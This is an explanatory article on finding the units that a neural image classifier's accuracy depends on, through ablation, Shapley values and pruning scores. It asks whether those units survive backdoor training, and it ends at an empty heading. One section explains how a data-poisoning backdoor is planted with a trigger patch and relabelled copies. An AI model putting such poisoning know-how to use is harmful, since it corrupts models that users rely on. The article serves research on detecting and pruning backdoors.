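# Key neurons in deep networks: finding the units that test accuracy depends on, and testing whether they survive backdoor training

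## Units, clean accuracy and backdoors: the concepts needed

Key neurons are the parts of a trained neural network on which its accuracy most depends. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used the term for image classifiers in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* and argued that most of these neurons remain key when an attacker tampers with the training data. The tampering creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. A backdoored network can classify ordinary pictures about as well as a network trained on untampered data. The question is whether its accuracy depends on the same neurons.

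### Units, channels and layers

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers, arranged in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training changes the weights and biases in small steps until the network's outputs on labelled examples are close to the labels. The last layer of an image classifier gives one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

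Most image classifiers in this literature are convolutional. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small window of the image or of the previous layer's output. The neurons that share one set of weights, called a filter, form a channel, with one neuron for each window position. If the filter responds to vertical edges, the channel maps where those edges are. The first layer of the digit classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) has 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels. Sliding them over a 28 × 28 image gives 16 channels of 24 × 24 neurons, so the layer has 9,216 neurons but only 16 filters to keep or remove.

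A unit is one channel and its filter in a convolutional layer, or one neuron in a fully connected layer, where every neuron has its own weights. Many papers say "neuron" for both. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), for example, uses "pruning a neuron" to mean reducing a layer's output channels by one.

Many convolutional networks apply batch normalisation between the filter and the non-linear function. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. For each channel, it takes all the values over a small batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so that the results have mean 0 and variance 1. It then computes y = γx̂ + β, where x̂ is the normalised value and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns separately for each channel.

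The scale γ matters when looking for key units because it sets how strongly a channel's output varies with the image. A channel with γ = 0 passes on the constant β for every image. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) used this property in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, where they removed the channels whose scales were closest to zero.

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images that were not used in training. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this field, has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One percentage point of test accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore 100 images.

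### How a poisoning backdoor works

Suppose an attacker copies 2,500 of the 50,000 training pictures, overwrites a 4 × 4 square in a bottom corner of each copy with a fixed pattern, labels every copy "ship", and mixes the copies in with the originals. The pattern is called the trigger, and adding the copies is called poisoning. The network is then trained as usual. The copies show different things, such as cats, trucks and frogs, and share only their label and those 16 of 1,024 pixels, so the network can fit the labels by learning that the pattern means "ship". Yin and colleagues used the same patch size and 5 per cent share.

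Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is test accuracy on pictures without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of test pictures with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class. Pictures that already belong to that class are best left out, because with ten classes of equal size, a perfect network without a backdoor would otherwise have an attack success rate of 10 per cent.

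A successful backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, partly because the attacker needs the user to accept the network. Gu and colleagues describe a user who outsources training, tests the returned network on private images, and rejects it if its accuracy is too low.

The training data also make this easy. They still include the original pictures with their correct labels, and the trigger does not occur in those pictures, so learning the backdoor hardly conflicts with learning the original task. Gu and colleagues put their trigger in a corner that is dark in every clean digit. With a single bright pixel as the trigger, they trained the network to read one digit as another, and tried all 90 pairs. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a baseline of about 0.5 per cent, and in some cases it fell. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most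 0.09 per cent of the triggered images.

The network must also have spare capacity to learn the extra behaviour. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg infer from the success of such attacks that the victim networks do. They removed neurons from the last convolutional layer of three backdoored networks, starting with those least active on clean inputs. When the attack collapsed, they had removed between 68 and 82 per cent of the layer's neurons, and clean accuracy was still close to its original level. This is good evidence of spare capacity in that layer, but they did not prune any others.

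Overall clean accuracy can be almost unchanged even when accuracy on one class falls sharply. In the traffic-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, a network backdoored with a small picture of a bomb as the trigger had a clean accuracy of 87.1 per cent, against 90.0 for the clean network. On speed-limit signs alone, accuracy fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. A comparison of key units based only on overall accuracy would miss whatever changed for that class.

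### Pruning, masks and lottery tickets

Pruning removes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller and faster. A common method is to train a large network, remove the parts that score lowest on some measure of importance, and train the remainder a little longer, which is called fine-tuning. The pruning rate p is the share removed. Removing a channel also removes all its incoming and outgoing connections. Trained networks can tolerate a lot of pruning. Liu, Li and colleagues removed 70 per cent of the channels of a VGGNet, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and its test error on CIFAR-10 went from 6.34 to 6.20 per cent. They had trained the network with a penalty that pushed the scales towards zero, and they fine-tuned it after pruning, so the result does not show how the same cut would affect an ordinary network without fine-tuning.

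A mask is a list of ones and zeros that records what pruning keeps and what it removes. For a layer of eight channels and p = 0.25, the mask might be 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1, meaning that channels 3 and 7 are removed. Researchers can compare the structure of two networks directly by counting the positions at which their masks differ (the Hamming distance). The mask depends partly on how the pruning rule sets its threshold. Some rules remove the same share of channels from every layer. Others, including network slimming, rank all the network's channels together, so one layer may lose most of its channels while another loses none.

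*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposes that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork, called a winning ticket, which can be trained alone from its original starting values to match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. To find one, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, pruned the weights of smallest magnitude, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and repeated the cycle. On a small digit classifier, the tickets kept the original accuracy until about 3 per cent of the weights remained. When the same subnetworks were given new random starting values, accuracy began to fall when about 21 per cent of the weights remained. Frankle and Carbin concluded that the starting values matter as well as the structure.

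Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) challenged that conclusion in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They found that with the best learning rate (the size of the training steps), the original starting values gave no advantage over new random ones. Frankle and Carbin had themselves reported that their method was sensitive to the learning rate in deeper networks.

Their masks covered single weights, which makes them far more detailed than a list of units. The largest network they tested has 20 million weights but only about 5,500 channels. The key-neuron claim relies on a variant that masks channels instead. You, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Drawing early-bird tickets* that a channel mask settles early in training. *Winning Lottery Tickets in Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes the search, which prunes provisionally at every step, compares each new mask with the last, and stops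 when the Hamming distance between them drops below a limit. In that work, this happened in the fourth to sixth pass through the data. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate images. Yin and colleagues also drew their masks this way, so their masks record which channels ranked highest early in training, and a channel's rank could still change before training ends.

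### Two tests of "decisive"

Yin and colleagues define key neurons as "neurons with decisive roles on the high test accuracy". They suppose that most key neurons survive whether or not the training data contain a backdoor, and they give this as the reason clean accuracy stays high. "Decisive" can mean that accuracy falls when the unit is removed, or that a pruning rule keeps the unit. The definition suggests the first meaning, but the experiments use the second, treating neurons that remain at higher pruning rates as more important.

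Removal is closer to the plain sense of the word, but it makes most single units look dispensable. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that disabling one unit does little damage to accuracy averaged over all classes but tends to seriously damage accuracy on a few of them. Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. If two units do the same job, removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, and accuracy falls only when both are removed.

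Retention has a different weakness, which is that the experimenter fixes p beforehand. At p = 0.3 the rule keeps 70 per cent of the units, however many the network needs. Keeping a unit also doesn't show that it was hard to replace. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested a VGG-16 network pruned by a rule that removes the filters with the smallest weights, up to a preset share of each layer. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the pruned network reached 93.41 per cent accuracy. A network of the same shape trained from new random weights reached 93.62 per cent, or 93.78 per cent with longer training. Such a rule produces the same shape whichever filters it removes, so its choice of filters gave no measurable advantage.

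*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) re-examined the comparison under different settings and concluded the opposite, that fine-tuning a pruned network beats training from scratch when whole filters are removed. If so, the inherited weights help. Showing that the chosen filters were indispensable would still require another experiment with a different choice of filters, and *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) presents evidence that a single network contains many winning tickets.

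A pruning rule may keep parts that do nothing for clean accuracy. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pruned backdoored networks by weight magnitude and found subnetworks in which the backdoor worked nearly as well as before, while accuracy on clean images had dropped to chance. In their CIFAR-10 example, this happened only after more than 99.97 per cent of the weights were removed, far beyond the rates in the key-neuron study, and the masks applied to individual weights rather than whole units. Still, the result means that surviving pruning does not by itself show that a part contributes to clean accuracy.

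### Accuracy, position and function

It is easy to confuse three questions when discussing the claim: whether accuracy survives the backdoor, whether the same unit positions stay important, and whether the units at those positions still compute the same thing.

Whether accuracy survives backdoor training is the simplest question to settle, since it needs only a test set, but we learn little about the units from the answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained the unpruned VGG-16 from five random seeds, and the accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points, although nothing made the units in one run correspond to those in another. We would therefore expect equal accuracy from two networks whether or not they share their key units.

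To tell whether key units are in the same positions in two networks, a researcher has to compare masks, or the effects of removal, unit by unit. The numbering of units is arbitrary, since swapping channels 3 and 7 of a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any of the network's outputs. Channel 3 in one network therefore corresponds to channel 3 in another only if the networks have something in common, such as the same starting values. This is why Yin and colleagues fixed all random seeds, leaving the poisoned data as the only difference between the runs. They infer that clean accuracy holds up because the masks overlap. That is one possible explanation, but clean accuracy could hold up just as well if the backdoored network used different units.

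Comparing masks does not reveal whether a unit has the same function in both networks, since it may rank high in both and respond to different things in each. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built an attack that causes this by concentrating the clean and the backdoor behaviour on the same neurons, so that pruning could not separate them. Those neurons matter for clean accuracy, as key neurons should, but they also respond to the trigger. Such a change can be detected only by looking at the units' outputs. Gu and colleagues did this for their traffic-sign network and found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, while the trigger left the others unaffected. However, they compared clean and triggered pictures within one backdoored network. A test of whether a key unit still does its old job would have to show the same clean pictures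 to the backdoored network and its honestly trained twin, and compare that unit's output in both.

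## Finding decisive units by removing them

Ablation is the procedure of disabling a unit in a trained network and measuring accuracy again to find out whether the network depends on that unit. The experimenter picks a unit, holds its output at a constant value, runs held-out images through the otherwise unchanged network, records the fall in accuracy, and restores the unit before moving to the next. Each step involves a choice that can affect which units turn out to be decisive.

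### What to remove and what to put in its place

The effects of parts much smaller than a channel are hard to measure. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ablated single weights and ranked them by how much accuracy fell. They acknowledge that the changes were close to noise in large networks, so their ranking is more reliable for LeNet-5, a small network, than for the ResNets they also tested.

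Erasing a whole channel also reduced accuracy on individual classes more than erasing a random mixture of channels did. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports this from a control experiment on one layer of AlexNet and one of ResNet-18.

Batch normalisation complicates removing a filter. Setting the filter's weights and bias to zero makes it output zero, but the normalisation then turns that zero into γ(0 − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation stored during training, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. With γ = 1, β = 0.5, μ = −2 and σ = 1, the result is 2.5 for every image. The experimenter therefore has to set the channel's output to zero after the normalisation and the ReLU.

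However, zero is not always a neutral value. Suppose a channel's output averages 5 and varies between 4 and 6 depending on the image. The next layer's weights were trained with that average. Replacing the output with 0 removes the variation, but it also shifts the next layer's input by an amount that never occurred in training, and that shift alone may lower accuracy. Replacing it with its mean, 5, removes only the variation. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) use the mean for this reason in *Neuron Shapley*, although they call the operation "zeroing out".

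Replacing a channel's output with its mean can also do significantly more damage than replacing it with zero, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* when they removed growing numbers of channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10. This is likely because many channels output zero for most images after the ReLU and rarely output their mean. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using each neuron's most frequent value instead, which would suit both channels that usually output zero and those that don't.

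*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the opposite order for language models, where replacing a unit's output with zero is harsher. Researchers who study language models also use resampling, which replaces the unit's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen input. Resampling and mean replacement can give different results because resampling averages the effects of many replacements, while mean replacement gives the effect of one average value (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

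The choice of replacement value matters most when little of the network remains. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares zero, mean and resampled replacement on the same components of transformers. The results varied by 7 percentage points across the three methods when the experimenters replaced only those components, and by 30 points when they kept those components and replaced everything else. Pruning without fine-tuning also keeps only part of the network, so it may be similarly sensitive. An experimenter with no strong reason to prefer one value can run both zero and mean replacement and check whether the same units rank highest.

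### Which accuracy, and on which images

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* shows that removing one channel can barely change overall accuracy but sharply lower accuracy on particular classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

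The number of classes explains much of the contrast. A 23-point drop in accuracy on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same drop would lower it by 2.3 points, or 230 test images. Overall accuracy is therefore less misleading on CIFAR-10 than on datasets with many classes, though it still doesn't show which class lost accuracy.

Class scores are noisier, though. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so one image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Chance therefore partly determines which class's accuracy falls most when a unit is removed. The remedy is to pick units on one set of images and measure the damage on another. Ghorbani and Zou did this by splitting ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in half.

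Accuracy changes only when the network's first choice changes, so some experimenters use finer measures. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of all classes.

Retraining the network can hide the damage from removal, so the experimenter should measure accuracy before retraining. Chen, Yin and colleagues sorted the weights of their networks by size, divided them into ten equal groups, removed one group and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the ResNets recovered from the removal of any group except the largest weights. Without that group, accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent, which is chance. They suggest that part of this failure may be due to lost capacity rather than anything special about those weights.

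Without retraining, networks are far more fragile. When Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in random order from Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, losing about 10 per cent of them destroyed its accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues could remove far more of their VGGNet, but they trained it specially beforehand and fine-tuned it afterwards. Fine-tuning gives a network the chance to learn to do without the removed units, so ablation without retraining is a better measure of what it uses now. It is also a better test of Yin and colleagues' claim, which is about the neurons behind a trained network's accuracy.

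### Redundant units

A classifier with ten classes might have three units, a, b and c. Its accuracy is 90 per cent as long as c works and at least one of a and b works. Otherwise its accuracy is at chance, 10 per cent. Removing only a or only b doesn't change accuracy, because the other one is enough, while removing c lowers it by 80 points. If we removed units one at a time, we would therefore identify only c as decisive, even though removing a and b together also lowers accuracy by 80 points.

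Redundancy could mislead anyone comparing an honestly trained network with a backdoored one. Suppose that in the backdoored network, unit b responds only to the trigger. Unit a does exactly what it did before, but removing it now lowers accuracy by 80 points instead of 0, so single ablation would identify a as a new key unit.

Testing pairs would solve the three-unit case, but the 17,216 filters that Ghorbani and Zou scored in Inception-v3 form about 148 million pairs, and testing them all would still miss a function with three copies. Greedy removal needs far fewer tests. The experimenter removes the unit whose loss does the most damage, retests the remaining units, and repeats. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* uses this method for one class at a time. In the last convolutional layer of the places network, removing the five most damaging channels lowered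 a class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels made almost no difference. But greedy removal fails in the three-unit example, because removing c first drops accuracy to chance, and further removals then can't reveal a and b.

*Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025) reverses the test by silencing all the weights except those leading out of one filter and examining what that filter can do alone. It uses VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Two duplicate filters would both score well on this test, but it does not measure how much the network would lose if either were removed.

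### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Applied to a network, it tests each unit in combination with every possible set of the others. Imagine switching on the three units one at a time, starting from a network in which none works, and crediting each unit with the rise in accuracy when it comes on. There are six possible orders:

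| Order of switching on | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| c, a, b | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 13.3 | 53.3 |

The averages are the Shapley values. Unit c still scores highest, but a and b no longer look useless.

In general, let N be the set of all n units and V(S) the network's accuracy when only the units in S work. The Shapley value of unit i is

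φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. For unit a, only S = {c} gives a rise in accuracy. Its weight is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, and 80/6 = 13.3.

The same quantity can be written as an average over random orders π:

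φ(i) = E[ V(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − V(Pᵢ) ],

where Pᵢ is the set of units that come before i in π. This form is more useful in practice, because an experimenter can estimate an average from a sample of orders.

The scores add up to V(N) − V(∅), the accuracy of the whole network minus its accuracy with every unit disabled. The Shapley value is the only way to divide this total that also gives zero to a unit that never changes accuracy, gives equal scores to interchangeable units, and is additive across performance measures. Because of additivity, when classes are of equal size, a unit's overall score is the average of its scores on the separate classes, so a unit that helps one class and equally harms another scores zero overall.

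A Shapley value is a share of the credit, and it does not predict how much accuracy will fall when units are removed. The values of units a and b add up to 26.7 points, but removing both lowers accuracy by 80. The gap grows with the number of duplicates. If c needs any one of m interchangeable units, each of them scores 80/(m(m + 1)). With ten duplicates that is 0.7 points each, although removing all ten would still lower accuracy by 80. In the backdoored network where b no longer helps, a's score rises from 13.3 to 40. This is a smaller jump than under single ablation, where it rises from 0 to 80, but a's score still changes because b changed.

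### Estimating the scores in a large network

Inception-v3's filters have 2 to the power of 17,216 possible subsets, so nobody can compute the values exactly. Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm only tries to identify the k highest-scoring units, with k = 100 in their experiments. It works as follows:

1. Set every unit's estimated score to zero and put all units on a list of undecided units.
2. Draw a random order. Starting from the complete network, disable the units one after another in that order. For each undecided unit, the fall in accuracy at its removal is one sample of its contribution.
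3. Once accuracy has dropped below a preset threshold, treat the network as dead and count every later contribution in this round as zero. This is the truncation.
4. Update the mean and variance of each undecided unit's samples and compute a confidence interval around the mean.
5. Find the k-th largest estimate. Keep on the undecided list only the units whose intervals contain that value, allowing for a small tolerance.
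6. Return to step 2 with a new order, and stop when the list is empty.

For a unit with t samples and sample variance s², the interval extends on either side of the mean by √(2 ln(2/δ) s²/t) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(t − 1)), where δ is the accepted probability of error. The interval narrows as samples accumulate. The selective sampling in steps 4 and 5 comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines without wasting plays on machines that are clearly worse.

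Ghorbani and Zou compared the algorithm with plain random sampling on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters that they trained to tell men's faces from women's. The algorithm needed 8.7 per cent as many samples, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Truncation cut the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Even so, scoring Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

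The fragility that makes truncation work also limits how much redundancy the scores can reveal. Suppose a network fails after losing a random tenth of its filters. A unit without a substitute gets credit whenever it is in that first tenth, or in about one in ten removal orders. Two duplicates must both be in the first tenth for either to get credit, which happens in about one order in a hundred, and only the later one gets it. Each duplicate therefore scores about a twentieth as much as the unit without a substitute, whereas unit a scored a quarter as much as unit c in the three-unit example. So in a real network, the top 100 units will still mostly be ones that nothing else can replace.

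### How few filters are decisive

Ghorbani and Zou found that Inception-v3's accuracy is highly concentrated in a few filters. If it were spread evenly, each filter would contribute about 0.004 percentage points. On images they had not used for scoring, removing the 10 top-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. Removing the top 30 or so reduced accuracy to chance.

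Such a large effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the random comparison could be stricter. More of the top 100 filters were in early layers, and damage there passes through all the later ones. Drawing the random filters from the same layers as the top-scoring ones would separate the effect of the layer from that of the particular filters.

Ghorbani and Zou then looked for filters specific to one class. They set aside the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, and scored the rest by the share of one class's images that the network recognised. They show results for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells. Removing the 40 top-scoring filters for one of these classes badly damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, recognition fell to 20 per cent after 10 removals and to 8 per cent after 20. The class-specific filters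 were more common in deeper layers.

The class figures are rough because each class had only 25 images for scoring and 25 for testing, so one test image changes a class's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Overall accuracy unsurprisingly survived, since the experimenters had already excluded the filters that mattered most for it from removal. The fall in class accuracy is more informative, because it means that filters outside the top fifth can still be decisive for a class.

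The number of decisive units also depends on how the network was trained. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off a random half of the filters at each training step and so encourages redundancy. This network was 95.0 per cent accurate, against 98.0 for the original, but it withstood the loss of high-scoring filters better. It also tolerated the removal of almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring. But removing the top 30, about 1 per cent of its filters, still destroyed its performance.

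*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found that dropout can move specialisation from one layer to another. Training AlexNet with channel dropout in its last convolutional layer made individual classes depend much less on single channels in that layer, but more on channels in the layer before it.

Penalising large weights during training concentrates accuracy in fewer units. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) computed Shapley values for the neurons in small handwritten-digit classifiers, trained with or without this penalty. Each had a hidden layer of 200 neurons. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced the penalised networks to chance, while the unpenalised ones still reached 50 per cent accuracy. Removing the other 160 had no effect on the penalised networks. The key neurons in the penalised networks often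 helped classify several digits, while some neurons in the unpenalised networks improved accuracy on certain digits and reduced it on others.

These networks were very small, but the finding suggests that an honest and a backdoored network trained with different dropout rates or weight penalties could have different key units for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

V does not have to be accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou scored the SqueezeNet's filters by their contribution to accuracy on a set of faces balanced by sex and skin colour. The network was only 54.7 per cent accurate on the Black women in this set. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised that figure to 81.9 per cent without retraining.

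They also used Inception-v3 to study adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a network misclassify it. Here they defined V as the attack's success rate minus accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 67 per cent. An attacker who knew which filters were missing could still design a new attack. This ranking of filters had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy, so the filters most useful to the attack were mostly different from those most important for accuracy.

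Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) later applied the same scoring method to ResNet-18 in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*. As the network learns a series of tasks, they freeze the highest-scoring filters after each one so that later training cannot overwrite them. On ImageNet, this beat the best competing method that stores no images from earlier tasks by 2.88 points in one test setting and 6.46 in another. The result suggests that the scores identify filters worth protecting, but the competing methods also differ in other ways, so the gain may not be due to the scores alone.

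### Reliance on single units and generalisation

Morcos and colleagues asked whether networks that generalise well (are accurate on new images) rely less on individual units than networks that generalise poorly. They removed more and more units in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed. If accuracy drops after only a few removals, the network relies heavily on individual units.

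Morcos and colleagues first compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or wholly shuffled labels. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them. The memorising networks lost training accuracy sooner as units were removed, both in digit classifiers and in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The researchers reason that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly removed unit is more likely to be one that accuracy depends on.

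The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical shape on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data, varying only the starting values, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with various training settings, the area under the removal curve had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. These correlations do not establish that relying on fewer units makes a network generalise badly.

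Batch normalisation made networks consistently more robust to losing units. Dropout helped only up to a point. A network that had memorised shuffled labels while 20 per cent of its units were switched off at each training step could later lose about 20 per cent of them with little damage, but its accuracy fell quickly when more were removed. This can happen if the network stores just enough copies of what it has memorised to tolerate the dropout used in training.

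A network can be robust to random losses and still depend on a few particular filters. The finding that good networks rely little on single units is therefore consistent with Inception-v3's dependence on 30 filters, because the experiments chose units differently. Morcos and colleagues removed them at random, and in Ghorbani and Zou's experiment random removals also had no effect until many filters were removed.

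The wrong labels in a backdoored network's training data follow one simple rule based on the trigger, whereas shuffled labels have no pattern. Having some wrong labels therefore doesn't imply that a backdoored network relies more on single units. An experimenter could test whether reliance changes by plotting removal curves for a clean and a backdoored network side by side.

### Why class selectivity is a poor guide

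Removing units one by one is slow, so it would be convenient to recognise important units by their responses. An obvious candidate is the unit that responds strongly to one class, such as the "cat neurons" that DeepMind (2018) mentions in its summary of this research. Morcos and colleagues measured this property with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average output for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average output for all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all.

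A unit can be informative and still have a low index. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that outputs 0.5 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle would separate the two groups perfectly, but its index would be only 0.29, because its μ_max is 0.5 and its μ_rest is 0.28.

In digit classifiers, Morcos and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.095) between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

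Those figures are for overall performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* confirms that selective channels matter less for overall accuracy, but finds that they matter more for the class whose accuracy drops most when they are removed. The bed channel is compatible with both results, since removing it lowers overall accuracy slightly and accuracy on youth hostels a lot.

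Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance, because a highly selective unit with an equally selective duplicate would look unimportant when removed alone. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that earlier research mostly judged selectivity by removing single units, or changed it only indirectly, for instance by adding batch normalisation.

Hayne and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing units in groups. For each class, they sorted every layer's units by selectivity for that class and by average activity, divided them into 16 equal groups, and disabled one group at a time. They tested 50 ImageNet classes in AlexNet and eight in VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage to its class, while removing many other selective groups did little. The size of the effect varied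 widely. In one layer of AlexNet, removing the most damaging group lowered the rank of the correct answer for bookcases by nearly 300 places on average, but for juncos, a kind of bird, no group in any layer lowered it by more than 60.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) also reports that, in a model of the brain's visual areas, suppressing the 10 per cent of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition specifically. The face-selective units in that model are clustered together. An ordinary classifier could respond differently because the same function may be more scattered.

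## Ranking units from weights and gradients

Removing units one at a time takes a full run through the test images for every unit, and a Shapley ranking takes far more. Pruning researchers mostly use scores that need less computation, which they calculate from the weights alone or from gradients, the derivatives that training already uses. Yin and colleagues took their key neurons from a ranking of this kind, so their claim depends on what such rankings measure.

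### Filter norm

The simplest score is the total size of a filter's weights, its L1 norm:

s = Σ |w|.

Some researchers use the L2 norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Both norms can be computed without any images. The usual pruning rule removes the filters with the smallest s in each layer, on the assumption that small weights produce small and therefore unimportant outputs.

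Batch normalisation undermines that assumption. If we multiply all of a filter's weights by 10, its outputs grow tenfold, and so do their mean and standard deviation. Normalisation then gives the same values as before, so the network's answers don't change even though the filter's norm is ten times larger. The norm also leaves out the weights that lead from the channel to the next layer. If those are close to zero, the channel has little influence, however large the filter's norm is.

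The size of a weight gives some information about how much a trained network depends on it. When Chen, Yin and colleagues removed groups of weights from ResNets and retrained them in 2026, the networks recovered unless the largest weights had been removed. But filter norm did worse than the batch-normalisation scale, the score used in network slimming, when Liu, Li and colleagues used each to choose which channels to remove from a VGGNet. With 88.5 per cent of the parameters removed, the test error on CIFAR-10 was 6.88 per cent with filter norm and 6.20 per cent with network slimming. On CIFAR-100 the errors were 28.36 and 26.52 per cent. The choice of score may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods also left different numbers of channels in each layer and only the slimmed network had gone through special training.

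### The batch-normalisation scale

Network slimming ranks channels by γ, the learned scale in batch normalisation. Since the normalised values have variance 1, the absolute value of γ is the standard deviation of the channel's output just before the ReLU. Liu, Li and colleagues train the network to minimise

L = Σ l(f(x, W), y) + λ Σ |γ|.

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss over the training examples. The second runs over all channels and penalises large scales, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. A channel therefore keeps a large scale only if doing so reduces the classification loss enough to offset the penalty. After training, the researchers sort all the scales in the network and remove the channels below a chosen percentile. This step requires no further images or passes through the network.

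The penalty makes the ranking much clearer. In a VGGNet trained on CIFAR-10 without it, the scales had a fairly flat distribution. Such a distribution has no natural place to cut, so small accidental differences in scale can decide which channels survive. With λ = 0.0001, almost all of the scales were close to zero.

Liu, Li and colleagues explain that a scale would mean little without batch normalisation, because one could shrink the scale, enlarge the filter's weights to match, and leave the network's outputs the same. A similar rescaling is possible on the other side of the ReLU, even with batch normalisation. Doubling a channel's γ and β and halving the weights that lead from it to the next layer moves the channel up the ranking without changing what the network computes.

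The shift β can also make the ranking misleading. A channel with γ = 1 and β = −5 outputs zero unless its normalised value is more than five standard deviations above the mean, so it is off for almost every image. It still ranks above a channel with γ = 0.5 and β = 0, which is on about half the time.

Scales from different layers may not be comparable either. On a small digit classifier, Liu, Li and colleagues found that a single threshold for the whole network sometimes removed an entire layer. A network without skip connections cannot work with a layer missing, so at least some of that layer's units must have been important. The researchers removed 80 per cent of each hidden layer instead.

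The position of batch normalisation affects which channels a mask refers to. In a plain VGG network, γ describes a channel that the layer produces, but in some residual networks batch normalisation comes before the convolution, so γ describes a channel that the layer receives as input.

### Early-bird tickets

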